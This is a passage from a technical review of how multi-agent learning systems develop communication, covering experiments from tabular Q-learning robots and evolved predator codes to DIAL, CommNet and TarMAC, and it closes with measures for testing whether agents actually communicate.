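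The robots took turns controlling the push. The robot in control used the combined readings to choose an action for itself and one for its partner, and sent the partner its action by radio. After both had acted, each robot computed a reward from the new readings. The reward was positive if the robots had turned towards the light and negative if they had turned away. Each robot learned a table that rated 25 pairs of actions in each of 25 combined sensor states, for a total of 625 entries. It chose the best-rated pair 75% of the time and a random pair otherwise.

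Both robots learned the desired policy in over 85% of trials, after 7.3 minutes on average. One became a left-pusher and the other a right-pusher, depending on which side of the box each was on. Mataric noted that they did not learn a language, because she had programmed them to report their sensor readings. They learned which action to send to the partner, but the meaning of each command was fixed.

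In the second experiment, four robots collected pucks and carried them home. They already had routines for searching, picking up and returning, but had to learn when to give way to another robot, when to report the location of pucks, and when to follow a report. Each robot represented its situation as six yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it was near pucks or had received a message. It chose among four behaviours: stop, proceed, send a message, or go to the place named in a message. It learned the value of sending a message in the same way as the value of the other three.

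This was difficult to learn from reward because a report helps the robot that receives it, and a robot that gives way delays its own reward. Mataric addressed this credit assignment problem by having the robots share reward over the radio. Each robot broadcast its current behaviour and reward to the robots nearby. When one robot gave way, the other reached its goal and shared the reward. Similarly, a robot that reported pucks received a share when others found them. A robot could also copy a neighbour's behaviour if the neighbour was earning reward. Later methods usually handle credit assignment inside the training algorithm.

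All four robots learned to give way and to report pucks in over 90% of trials, usually within 20 to 25 minutes. The group also took less time to collect a fixed number of pucks.

Two other features made learning easier. The robots followed the most recent message 30% of the time, regardless of what they had learned, so messages affected other robots' behavior from the beginning. The work area was also small, and the robots met often. Mataric gave no success rates for robots without shared reward or without the rule for following messages, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

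### Evolving a code on a message board

Other researchers used genetic algorithms, which test a population of strategies, keep the better ones, and produce new ones by combining and randomly changing them. Balch and Arkin describe an early simulation by Bruce MacLennan in which societies that evolved with communication were 84% fitter than those without it.

In *Talking Helps*, Jim and Giles (2000) used this approach on a pursuit problem. Four predators had to surround a prey on a 30-by-30 grid whose opposite edges joined. All the agents moved simultaneously and at the same speed. The predators could sense the prey's approximate distance and direction but could not see one another. At each step, every predator posted a string of binary digits to a shared message board. Each then read all four strings and used them, along with what it sensed of the prey, to choose its next move and its next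 string.

Every predator followed the same strategy, which was a table with one row for each situation it could face. There were four ranges of distance, eight directions and, with strings of l bits, 2⁴ˡ possible contents of the board. Each row needed two bits to specify one of four moves and another l bits for the next string. The table, or chromosome, therefore had the following length in bits:

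(2 + l) × 4 × 8 × 2⁴ˡ

| String length l | Possible boards | Rows in the table | Chromosome length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 64 |
| 1 | 16 | 512 | 1,536 |
| 2 | 256 | 8,192 | 32,768 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 131,072 | 655,360 |

Each extra bit in the chromosome doubles the number of possible strategies, so there are 2⁶⁴ strategies without messages and 2¹⁵³⁶ with one-bit strings. Jim and Giles tested strings of up to two bits.

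They showed that the four predators together are equivalent to a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine whose current state and input together determine its output and next state. The state is the content of the board, the input is what the predators sense, and the output is their four moves. The strings they post form the next state. Without messages, the machine has only one state, so the team can react only to what it senses at that moment. One-bit strings give it 16 possible states, and two-bit strings give it 256.

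In one evolved code, a predator with the prey at a given distance and direction moved south when the board read 1001 and west when it read 0111, posting a 1 in both cases. Jim and Giles found the codes very hard to interpret because no symbol seemed to have a consistent meaning.

Communicating predators caught the prey in 100% of test chases. Earlier researchers had found it impossible to reliably catch a prey that always ran in one direction, even when their predators could move more often than the prey. Two-bit message strings led to faster captures of this straight-running prey than one-bit strings did, but the two worked about equally well against a prey that moved at random.

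Part of this gain may have come from memory. The predators had no internal memory, but each could read its own previous string on the board. Comparing them with predators that posted nothing does not separate the benefit of reading others' strings from that of reading one's own. A test in which each predator could read only its own string would have separated the two.

Longer strings also took more generations to evolve, so Jim and Giles developed the language in stages. They took the best population of silent predators and enlarged its tables to allow one-bit strings, then later enlarged them again to allow two-bit strings. An enlarged strategy behaved like the old one at first, because the situations in its new rows had not yet come up. These strategies made up half of each new population, and the rest were random. The predators evolved in stages performed about as well as those that evolved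 with two-bit strings from the start, but needed far fewer generations. Against the straight-running prey, they used 87 board states on average, compared with 252.

To estimate how long the strings should be, Jim and Giles counted what a predator might usefully report. Four distances, eight directions and four next moves give 128 combinations. Their rule is to lengthen the strings until the board, which provides context, has at least as many states as each string has meanings. One-bit strings are too short by this rule, because each would have 64 meanings and the board would have only 16 states. Two-bit strings are long enough, with 32 meanings each and 256 board states. Jim and Giles called this estimate pessimistic, and one bit was enough against the random prey. They did not test the rule on other problems.

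Success with a genetic algorithm does not show that separate learners would find such a code. All four predators used the same chromosome, which contained both the rule for posting strings and the rule for responding to them. The algorithm could therefore test a complete protocol in each chase, whereas independent learners have to find matching rules separately. The fitness score also helped because, until a strategy made its first capture, it earned credit for staying near the prey and blocking its path.

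Wagner, Reggia and colleagues reviewed the wider field in *Progress in the Simulation of Emergent Communication and Language* (2003). They sorted simulations by whether the agents acted in an artificial world and whether their messages had parts. The simplest group had 24 studies, in which agents only sent and received single signals. Ten used evolution, nine used learning, four combined the two, and one used another method. Shared codes emerged readily. Evolving agents agreed on a code most easily when the sender benefited from being understood, while agents that learned by observing others did so most easily in small populations. Local dialects could form when agents interacted mainly with their neighbours.

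Many of the learning studies did not use reward. In a 1995 study that Wagner and colleagues describe in detail, Edwin Hutchins and Brian Hazlehurst trained neural networks to describe 12 pictures of the phases of the moon. A speaker and a listener saw the same picture, and the listener adjusted its description to match the speaker's. The agents came to share a distinct signal for each picture. Most of these 24 studies directly rewarded or enforced agreement during training, so they provide little evidence about whether a code would form as a by-product of some other task.

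### Learning to interpret messages

In *Decentralized Language Learning Through Acting* (2004), Goldman, Allen and Zilberstein worked on the receiver's half of the protocol. Their agents each already had their own language and knew how to act once they understood each other. Two agents took turns naming a square on a grid. The receiver went to the square it rated most likely to be the one named, and learned from the reward whether it was right.

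Suppose a grid has four squares and the receiver already knows the name of one. It then hears a new name, "C", which could refer to any of the other three squares with probability 1/3 each. If it goes to one of them and is right, the probability of that meaning rises to 1. If it is wrong, the probabilities of the other two rise to 1/2 each.

The agents also tried a language of coordinates, with one symbol for the column and another for the row. They learned the coordinates in 27 turns, compared with 156 for the names on the same grid, because each coordinate symbol appeared in many messages. But the computation took about two minutes instead of half a second. After a wrong guess, the receiver could not tell whether it had misunderstood the column, the row or both, and at one point it had to track 13,812 possible interpretations. When Goldman and colleagues changed the reward to show how many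 of the two symbols the receiver had misunderstood, the number of turns and the computing time fell sharply. Few real tasks supply this kind of feedback, though it is easy to provide in a simulation.

Allen and colleagues moved to a more realistic problem in which two agents controlled pumps and valves in a factory. Each agent could see only the liquid entering through its own duct and the state of its own equipment. The team received a higher reward when more liquid flowed out through fewer ducts. Each agent reported its observations and planned actions in its own language, and sending messages did not reduce the reward. Each knew how the factory worked, so it could compare the resulting flow with the possible meanings of the last message and discard the meanings that did not fit.

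With 100 vocabulary items each, the two agents understood each other completely after about 12,000 steps. Reward lagged behind understanding at first. After 2,900 steps, they had learned 25% of the language but earned only about 6% of the reward they would accumulate over the whole run. After 6,200 steps, they had learned 50% of the language and earned 27% of the reward.

Allen and colleagues also proved that such agents will eventually act optimally in the situations they keep meeting. The proof requires that the evidence always eventually favours a message's correct meaning over any wrong one the agent previously believed. It also requires senders to use words consistently. When both agents are still inventing a code, the sender's usage can change while the receiver is learning it.

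### Learning to send and respond together

In *Learning of communication codes in multi-agent reinforcement learning problem*, Kasai, Tenmoto and Kamiya (2008) used reinforcement learning to train agents on a pursuit task with signals that had no meaning at the start. Each agent learned one policy for choosing a signal from its observation and another for choosing a move from its observation and the signals it received. The researchers compared signals of zero to four bits. Agents with at least one bit did better than agents with none, and four bits gave the best result, but longer signals needed many more training iterations.

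A 2009 paper, Kasai, Kobayashi and Shinohara, *The Size of Message Set Needed for the Optimal Communication Policy*, described such work as rare. Other reinforcement learning studies, it noted, had usually fixed the meanings of messages in advance. That is true of Tan's and Mataric's experiments, although Yanco's robots were an earlier exception. The studies differ as follows:

| Study | What the designer fixed | What the agents acquired | Source of feedback |
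|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | Content and timing of messages | How to move | Captures |
| Yanco | Vocabulary and correct responses | Meanings of signals | Correct responses |
| Mataric, box | Form and meaning of messages | Own action and command to partner | Progress towards the light |
| Mataric, pucks | Content of messages | When to send, follow and give way | Own and neighbours' rewards |
| Jim and Giles | String length and shared board | Whole protocol, by evolution | Captures, with credit for staying close and blocking |
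| Allen and colleagues | Senders' languages and action plans | Meanings of received messages | Flow through the factory |
| Kasai and colleagues | Signal length | Whole protocol, by reinforcement | Reward from the pursuit |

The 2009 paper also describes a puzzle in which messages serve as memory. Two agents each walk along a lane made up of a start cell, a centre cell and a button cell. They must stand on their buttons at the same moment and then return. Neither can see the other or remember what it has done, so the centre cell looks the same on the way out and on the way back. If each agent's message depends only on its current cell, each sends the same message from the centre in both directions, and neither can tell which way to go.

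Two symbols are enough to solve the puzzle if an agent's next message can also depend on the last message it received. Both agents send 1 on the way out, switch to 2 on reaching the buttons, and keep sending 2 on the way back. An agent in the centre moves forward if it has received a 1 and back if it has received a 2. The pair completes the task in the minimum of four steps. In other experiments, more symbols than the theoretical minimum helped the agents during training, possibly because more codes would then work.

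*Emergence of Communication and Cooperative Behavior by Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports a similar experiment without a dedicated channel. Two agents earned reward for entering each other's territory and were penalized for colliding. They could also emit light, which had no use in the game except as a signal. They learned to use it to avoid collisions, and different pairs developed different codes. When the agents had working memory, one sometimes became the sender and the other followed its signals. The game did not require communication or reward it directly.

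These experiments show that a general learning method can produce a code without rewarding particular messages, at least in very small worlds. Tan, Mataric, and Jim and Giles all used tables with a separate entry for each situation, so learning the right response to one situation did not help with similar ones. Messages make such tables grow quickly. If three partners each send a four-bit signal, each observation can come with any of 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. A table is therefore impractical for agents that see through cameras or exchange longer messages, because they would rarely meet the same situation twice.

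## Deep networks: learning messages from reward or from gradients

With deep neural networks, agents no longer need a separate table entry for every situation. The network computes an agent's choice from its observation through several layers of arithmetic, and training adjusts the numbers used in each layer, called parameters. Similar observations tend to produce similar outputs, so what an agent learns in one situation carries over to others like it.

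Since 2016, researchers have trained the sender's network in two main ways. The first treats the message as an action, and the sender learns by trial and error which messages earn more reward. The second treats the message as a layer in a larger network that includes both sender and receiver. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in the message would change the receiver's error, then adjusts the sender's parameters to reduce that error. Foerster and colleagues compared the two methods on the same tasks.

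### Messages as actions: RIAL

The first method is reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL). Each agent has a deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values instead of looking them up in a table. The network is recurrent, meaning that its hidden state carries memory from one step to the next. At each step, it takes in the agent's observation and the other agents' latest messages, and outputs one value for each environment action in the set U and one for each message in the set M. The agent usually picks the environment action and the message with the highest values, but sometimes picks at random to explore.

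Scoring moves and messages separately keeps the network small. With 5 moves and 16 messages, it needs |U| + |M| = 21 outputs instead of |U| × |M| = 80.

Foerster and colleagues found two changes to standard deep Q-learning essential. First, they turned off experience replay, in which an agent stores its past experiences and trains on them repeatedly, because old experiences become misleading as the other agents learn. For example, a message that once sent a partner left may now send it right. Second, they gave each agent its own previous move and message as inputs, to make up for its partial view of the environment.

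RIAL can run with a separate network for each agent or with parameter sharing, in which all agents use copies of the same network. Sharing leaves far fewer parameters to learn. Agents that share parameters can still behave differently because they have different observations and hidden states, and each receives its own identification number as an input.

### Messages as a layer: DIAL

The second method, differentiable inter-agent learning or DIAL, works as follows:

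1. The sender's network outputs Q-values for its moves and a real number m for each bit of the message.
2. During training, the algorithm adds random noise with standard deviation σ to m. It then applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
3. The receiver's network takes the result as an input at the next step and computes its own Q-values.
4. Once the reward is known, the algorithm measures how far the receiver's Q-value was from its target, which is the reward plus the estimated value of what follows.
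5. Backpropagation, the standard method for tracing an error back through the layers of a network, carries this error through the receiver and the message into the sender. The algorithm adjusts both networks.
6. After training, the agents send only bits: 1 if m is above zero and 0 otherwise.

For a single message, the adjustment to the sender's parameters θ is proportional to a product of three terms:

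(receiver's error) × (change in receiver's Q-value per change in m) × (change in m per change in θ)

The sign of the product determines whether to raise or lower m, and its size determines by how much. In RIAL, the sender's only feedback is whether its message did better or worse than expected, which is little help before other agents respond to its messages. A DIAL sender learns to send whatever makes the receiver's estimates of return more accurate, and the receiver uses those estimates to choose better moves.

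DIAL also handles large alphabets more cheaply. RIAL needs 16 outputs to score 16 messages, whereas DIAL needs only four, one for each bit.

### The switch riddle and the digit games

Foerster and colleagues' first test was a riddle about prisoners in separate cells. Each day, a warden takes a randomly chosen prisoner to a room with a light switch, the group's only means of communication. The prisoner can see the switch, set it, and announce that everyone has visited the room. The team's reward is 1 for a correct announcement, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 if nobody makes an announcement before time runs out.

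The three-prisoner game lasted six days. All three visit the room within that time in about 74% of games, so the best possible average reward is about 0.74. The four-prisoner game lasted ten days, and even that small game has 4 to the power 354,288 possible joint policies.

The other two tests used images of handwritten digits. In the first, two agents each saw a digit and had to guess the other's after exchanging four one-bit messages. Four bits can distinguish 16 cases, enough for ten digits. In the second, each agent saw a red or green digit and could send only one bit before choosing between two actions. Knowing whether the partner's digit was odd or even was worth twice as much as knowing its colour, so a pair that settled on a code for colour would earn half the maximum reward.

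Foerster and colleagues published learning curves rather than final scores, but the order of the methods is clear:

| Task | DIAL | RIAL | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, three prisoners | Optimal, and fastest with shared parameters | Optimal, but slower | Far below both |
| Switch, four prisoners | Best of all with shared parameters | With separate networks, no better than no messages | Baseline |
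| Guess the digit, four bits | Optimal with shared parameters | Failed to learn | Far below DIAL |
| Colour or parity, one bit | Far ahead, and best with shared parameters | Fluctuated among inferior protocols | Zero |

In the three-prisoner version, the agents trained with DIAL found a simple code. After the second day, one position of the switch meant that one prisoner had visited the room, and the other position meant that two had. A prisoner who arrived for the first time and found the switch in the "two" position could make the announcement. In the digit-guessing game, the agents learned a binary code for the ten digits.

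Both parameter sharing and gradients helped. With four prisoners, DIAL with separate networks did about as well as RIAL with a shared one. But a conference reviewer of the paper by Foerster and colleagues pointed out that even the best method no longer found the optimal policy with four prisoners, despite about ten times as much training as with three, and doubted that DIAL would scale to many agents.

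### Why DIAL adds noise

A real number can carry much more information than a bit. Without noise, a sender could learn to use 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 as four different messages, and rounding them to 0 or 1 after training would reduce the four messages to two.

Noise makes intermediate values unreliable. If σ = 2 and the noise shifts m by up to 2 in either direction, the receiver gets anything from 0.12 to 0.88 when m is 0, but at least 0.98 when m is 6. A sender therefore does best with a strongly positive or strongly negative m, which rounding changes little. In the switch riddle, messages stayed near the middle of the range without noise but split into two separate groups when σ was 2. According to the appendix by Foerster and colleagues, a σ above 2 leaves only two values that a receiver can reliably tell apart, or one bit.

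The amount of noise needed depends on how much the agents would gain from sending more than the channel allows. Foerster and colleagues tested this by shortening the digit-guessing game. When the agents could exchange only one bit and σ was 0.5, they encoded extra information in it, and their reward fell to about 70% of its training level once the messages were rounded. With four bits, which were enough for the task, rounding did not reduce their reward at the same σ.

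### CommNet: averaged continuous messages

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, did without discrete symbols altogether. In their system, CommNet, an agent's message is its hidden state h, a list of numbers that the agent also uses to choose its move. Each of the J agents receives the average of the others' messages:

cⱼ = (sum of h over all agents except j) / (J − 1)

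The agent combines the average of its partners' messages with its own hidden state. It can repeat the exchange, typically twice, before it acts. Averaging allows agents to join or leave at any time, but the receiver can't tell who sent what. If one partner sends 0 and another sends 1, the receiver gets 0.5, and it would get the same value if they swapped messages.

In one test, five agents drawn at random from a pool of 500 each had to pull one of five levers without choosing the same lever as another agent. Each agent knew only its own identification number. CommNet agents trained by reinforcement pulled 94% of the levers on average, compared with 59% for agents without communication. The 59% is a weak baseline, since pulling levers uniformly at random would give 67%.

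A second test, the traffic junction, became a standard benchmark. Cars follow fixed routes across a grid and choose at each step whether to advance or brake. They see only the neighbouring cells, and a run fails if any two cars collide. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also trained agents that sent discrete symbols and learned them from reward, much as in RIAL. The failure rates were as follows:

| Version of the task | No messages | Discrete symbols, learned from reward | CommNet |
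|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, simple network | 20.6% | 15.8% | 2.2% |
| Standard, network with long-term memory | 9.4% | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| Easy, two one-way roads | 15.8% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Hard, four linked junctions | 26.9% | 28.2% | 22.5% |

Symbols learned from reward helped a great deal only in the easy version. CommNet did better throughout, though in the hard version the gap was smaller than the variation between training runs. CommNet's messages also carry more information than the symbols, as well as passing gradients, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the gradients.

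### Learning when to send and whom to address

CommNet adds nothing to the action set, because every agent sends its hidden state at every step. *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) adds the choice to send or stay silent. In its system, IC3Net, each agent has a gate g that is 1 or 0, and the algorithm multiplies the agent's message by g before averaging. Agents learn the content of messages through backpropagation, but they learn the gate from reward, as they learn their moves.

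IC3Net also rewards each agent for its own results instead of giving every agent the team average. On a medium traffic junction where cars could see nothing around them, it succeeded in 89.3% of runs, against 54.3% for CommNet. Singh and colleagues fixed the gate open in these tests, so the gain came from the individual rewards. They recommended an open gate for fully cooperative tasks, where agents almost always benefit from communicating. The gate matters more when agents compete, since they may do better by staying silent.

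*TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2018) gives agents a way to choose whom to address. Each message has a value, which holds the content, and a signature, which describes the kind of agent it is meant for. Each receiver produces a query describing what it needs. The system multiplies the query by each signature, number by number, and adds up the products to get a match score. It then scales the scores and turns them into weights that sum to 1. For example, scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The receiver gets the weighted average of the values.

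A TarMAC agent broadcasts every message to everyone, and weights determine how much of each message a receiver uses. This can reduce distraction, but it does not reduce radio traffic. The agent's action set does not grow because it makes no discrete choice of recipient, although *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) classes TarMAC among methods that let agents choose their recipients.

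Das and colleagues compared TarMAC with plain averaging, using four agents that looked for coloured shapes on a large grid. When all four were looking for red, both methods succeeded 89.5% of the time. When the agents had different targets, TarMAC succeeded 85.8% of the time and averaging 82.4%. This fits the purpose of addressing, which is useful only if agents need different information.

On the hard traffic junction, CommNet succeeded in 78.9% of runs and TarMAC in 84.6%. A second round of messages before each move raised TarMAC's rate to 97.1%, a larger gain than addressing had brought over CommNet. Longer messages helped much less, since messages with a single real number worked almost as well as messages with 64.

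### Training through a discrete channel

Much of the work after CommNet used continuous messages. Discrete messages use less bandwidth but interrupt the gradient. Rounding a message m to 0 or 1 gives the same bit whether m is 0.5 or 0.6, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and the sender's parameters do not change. During training, designers therefore use an estimator that replaces the zero slope with a usable one.

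Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared five estimators using the same version of DIAL:

| Estimator | What the receiver gets in training | Slope used to train the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | The rounded bit | 1, as if no rounding had taken place |
| DIAL's noisy unit | A noisy number between 0 and 1 | The slope of the noisy logistic function |
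| Gumbel-softmax | A number between 0 and 1 that approximates a random draw | The slope of the approximation |
| Straight-through noisy unit | A bit, rounded after adding noise | The slope of the noisy logistic function |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | A randomly drawn bit | The slope of the approximation |

With the Gumbel-softmax, the sender's output sets the probabilities of 0 and 1 for each bit. Adding Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each probability and choosing the value with the larger sum draws the bit with exactly those probabilities. The estimator replaces this choice with a smooth function so that gradients can pass through it. A temperature setting controls how close the results are to 0 or 1.

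In three of the four tests, each agent received a number, broadcast one message, and then had to say whether all the agents had the same number. The score was the number of agents that answered correctly, and guessing would get half of them right. In the fourth test, one agent guided another to a landmark, and scores closer to zero were better.

| Test | Best possible | Straight-through | Noisy unit | Gumbel-softmax | Straight-through noisy unit | Straight-through Gumbel-softmax |
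|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 4 numbers | 3 | 3.00 | 2.92 | 2.69 | 2.94 | 2.91 |
| 5 agents, 256 numbers | 5 | 4.97 | 4.60 | 4.59 | 4.67 | 4.76 |
| 10 agents, 2 numbers, errors in messages | 10 | 5.14 | 9.90 | 9.89 | 9.91 | 9.84 |
| Guiding to a landmark | – | −32.2 | −22.3 | −21.5 | −30.0 | −24.2 |

The straight-through estimator did best in the two number tests without channel errors, but worst in the landmark test. With 256 numbers, it came close to the maximum after 5,000 training iterations, while the other methods began to improve only after 15,000. The other methods all add noise, which obscures messages until the sender learns to make m large.

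When the channel flipped one random bit in half of all cases, agents trained with the straight-through estimator did no better than guessing. Overcoming such errors takes at least three bits. With two, 00 and 11 can both turn into 01, but with three, a receiver that reads 010 can conclude that the sender meant 000 rather than 111. Agents trained with the noisy estimators found such codes, whereas those trained with the straight-through estimator sent the same message for both numbers. Vanneste and colleagues suggested that noise in training helps agents explore different codes.

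Each result is an average over only five runs, and the landmark scores varied widely between runs. In *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation*, Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues (2023) added harder tests and a stronger algorithm for learning moves. They recommended the straight-through noisy unit as the only estimator that never failed, although it had scored second worst in the original landmark test.

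Their stronger algorithm was based on COMA, in which a central network estimates how much each agent's action contributed to the team's result. In earlier experiments by the same group, COMA agents chose from every combination of move and message and never learned a working protocol. The researchers blamed the size of the action set, but the lack of gradients from the receiving agents may also have contributed. Replacing the message actions with DIAL's gradients gave much better results.

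### Whether the team becomes one network

If gradients flow between agents, it is debatable whether they are separate agents. Sukhbaatar and colleagues acknowledged that when all agents receive the same reward, giving each its own controller is no different from treating them all as parts of one large network. On this view, a message is a signal inside one network, and it is unsurprising that the network learns to use it. A reviewer of the paper by Foerster and colleagues raised the related objection that people in teams do not share memories and that they treat what others say as part of what they observe.

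The objection limits where the method applies. Training requires access to the internals of both networks, so robots from different manufacturers cannot be trained together this way. Agents also cannot use the method to adapt to a new partner after deployment unless they have access to the partner's network. Finally, the method assumes that the sender should help the receiver, because the gradient changes messages to reduce the receiver's error whether or not the sender benefits.

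Foerster and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that centralised training is often available, though they acknowledged that not every problem allows it. A company that builds a team of robots can train them together in a simulator and then let them communicate only through the real channel. In DIAL, the agents are separate after training, and each acts on its own observations and the bits it receives.

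Sukhbaatar and colleagues also trained one fully connected network to control a whole team in a simulated battle. With simple networks, it won only 17.7% of battles, compared with 34.2% for agents that did not communicate and 44.5% for CommNet. CommNet evidently learned more easily because it divides the network into similar agents joined by a narrow channel.

The objection matters more if the question is whether independent agents can invent a code. Parameter sharing is also a form of central training, so of the four versions Foerster and colleagues tested, only RIAL with separate networks addresses that question. Its agents found an optimal protocol for three prisoners, but with four they did no better than agents without messages.

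### Limited and unreliable channels

Centralised training with decentralised execution is now the most common arrangement, according to Wittner's 2026 survey. Recent work concentrates on attention, as in TarMAC, and on communication graphs, which restrict each agent to certain partners. Attention requires a match score for every pair of agents, so computation grows quickly with team size. A sparse graph avoids much of this computation, but information from distant agents arrives late or not at all. One remedy is to have intermediate agents relay messages.

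*Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (Zhang, Zhong and Yu, 2026) describes most of these systems as variations on one cycle. Agents encode their hidden states as messages, the system selects who is connected to whom, and each agent combines the messages it receives and updates its hidden state. The cycle can run several times before the agents act. The paper compares five systems, the newest from 2021, on a small traffic junction. They include CommNet, IC3Net and TarMAC. Two rounds generally led to higher success rates than one but required more communication and computing.

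Several methods reduce how much agents send. Zhang and colleagues mention SchedNet, which learns which agents may broadcast at each step, and HetNet, which can convert messages to binary form. Vanneste and colleagues describe a different approach that Toru Lin and colleagues took in 2021. The sender learns to compress its observation into a discrete message from which a network can reconstruct the observation. This requires neither reward nor a gradient from the receiver, but the message may contain details that no agent needs.

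Zhang and colleagues propose adding a training penalty based on the entropy of messages relative to task performance. Entropy measures how unpredictable messages are. It is zero if an agent always sends the same message and two bits if it sends four different messages equally often. The researchers report that agents trained this way used more compact messages and performed as well as the original systems or better. But low entropy does not by itself shorten transmissions. An agent that sends 000 half the time and 111 the other half has a message entropy of one bit yet still transmits three bits each time, unless the designer also compresses the messages.

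Errors and delays have received less attention. Vanneste and colleagues summarize a 2020 method by Benjamin Freed and colleagues in which a randomized encoder turns the sender's real numbers into discrete messages and a randomized decoder approximately restores them. For training, the discrete channel then behaves like a continuous one with added noise, so gradients can pass through it. Wittner describes a method by Ikeda and colleagues for messages that arrive after a fixed delay, in which a recurrent network accumulates several late messages and the agent acts on the combined information.

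## How to test whether agents are communicating

Most studies of learned communication compare how well agents do with and without a channel. Every paper in Lowe and colleagues' 2019 survey of work with deep networks relied on reward or task success. A gain in either is encouraging, but it shows little about the protocol and may have a cause other than communication.

### What a rise in reward shows

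In a naming game, a sender describes an object and a receiver must identify it. The agents do nothing else, so if they succeed more often, the sender has become better at describing or the receiver better at interpreting. They may still interpret a signal differently. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) therefore describes a signalling game in which the researchers record successful coordination and shared interpretation separately.

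Agents that move as well as send messages can get higher rewards by moving better, without communicating better. For example, IC3Net's gain over CommNet came from rewarding each car individually. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents that learned a language during training did better at their task even when they sent no messages.

Lowe and colleagues count higher reward after adding a channel as sufficient evidence that agents are using it to communicate. This holds only if the channel provides nothing except other agents' messages. For Jim and Giles's predators, it also provided a form of memory. Agents may also be communicating even if reward doesn't rise, because they might have coordinated equally well without the channel by following a convention.

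### Positive signalling and positive listening

Lowe and colleagues split communication into positive signalling and positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message would change its behaviour, meaning that for some message m, the policy π(o, m) leads to a different expected course of action from π(o, 0), where o is the agent's observation and 0 is an empty message. Almost any agent with a channel meets these definitions to some degree, so researchers measure how strongly agents signal or listen.

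One might expect a sender to signal only if a receiver listens. Lowe and colleagues showed that this is not always true.

### Informative messages that receivers ignored

In their experiments, two agents played matrix games, in which each picks an action and a table gives both agents' rewards for every pair of actions. The agents had two, four or eight actions to choose from. Before acting, each sent one symbol from an alphabet of four, six or ten. Both could see all the rewards in the table, and their interests partly conflicted.

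When Lowe and colleagues kept the payoffs the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. They then drew new payoffs at random for each round, which made the agents' actions harder to predict. The messages carried information about the sender's next action, and charts of one agent's choices showed this link clearly. But when they changed a message and kept everything else the same, the receiver almost never changed its action.

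To find out why the messages were informative, the researchers retrained the agents under different conditions. The table gives speaker consistency, which measures how much a message reveals about the sender's next action. Zero means it reveals nothing.

| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Receiver gets random symbols instead of the messages | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
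| Message output never trained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for actions and messages | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The messages were just as informative when they never reached the receiver, so usefulness to the receiver cannot explain why they were informative. The cause was that one set of layers fed both the action output and the message output. Training made those layers separate situations that called for different actions, so the message output tended to produce different symbols before different actions, even when its own parameters were still random. The effect largely disappeared when actions and messages had separate networks.

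The receivers also had little reason to listen. Lowe and colleagues trained other networks to predict an agent's action, and these did about as well without the agent's message because the payoffs already gave the same information. The experiment shows that signalling without listening can happen, but not that it is common, and Lowe and colleagues did not claim otherwise. They warned that it could arise wherever moves and messages share layers, a common design that RIAL uses.

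### What each measure misses

Speaker consistency is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

Here p(a, m) is the share of rounds in which the agent sends m and then takes action a. The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2, but the table above uses natural logarithms. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) introduced the measure in a form scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The measure does not detect messages about anything except the sender's next action. Tan's scout, for example, moved at random, so it would score zero however useful its sightings of prey were.

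Context independence measures whether each concept, such as a colour, has its own symbol. For each concept c, the researcher finds the message m꜀ that most strongly indicates it, then averages p(m꜀ | c) × p(c | m꜀) over all concepts. A perfect code with one symbol per concept scores 1. If the sender alternates evenly between two synonyms for each concept, the score falls to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, although the receiver can still identify every concept. The measure also ignores how the receiver responds.

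Low message entropy for a given input, often taken as a sign of a consistent code, doesn't show that agents are communicating, because a sender that always sends the same symbol also has zero entropy and conveys nothing. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, describes a measure called effectiveness that partly solves this problem. Effectiveness, 1 − H(F | M)/H(F), is the share of the uncertainty about the input's features F that the message M removes, so it is zero for a constant message. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a measure with the same flaw as message entropy. It defines speaker consistency as the similarity of messages sent about the same type of event, so a constant message would get a perfect score. The same paper measures positive listening by the gain in reward when communication is on.

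Instantaneous coordination uses the same formula as speaker consistency, but with the receiver's next action in place of the sender's. To measure the causal influence of communication (CIC), the researcher intervenes in a given situation by holding the receiver's observation fixed, giving the receiver each possible message in turn, and recording how its action probabilities change. The researcher then calculates the mutual information between message and action within each situation and averages it over situations.

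### A worked example

Suppose a sender and a receiver see the same toss of a fair coin. Both go left on heads and right on tails. The sender sends m₀ before going left and m₁ before going right, but the receiver ignores the messages. The pairs (left, m₀) and (right, m₁) each occur half the time, so

SC = 2 × 0.5 × log₂ [0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5)] = 1 bit

Instantaneous coordination is also one bit, because the receiver's moves match the messages perfectly. But the receiver goes left on heads and right on tails whether it gets m₀ or m₁. Within each situation, p(a, m) therefore equals p(a) p(m), so every logarithm is zero and the causal influence is zero.

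In two variations, the receiver uses the message. In the first, the receiver cannot see the coin and goes where the message indicates. In the second, it sees only another coin, which determines whether it should join the sender or go the opposite way.

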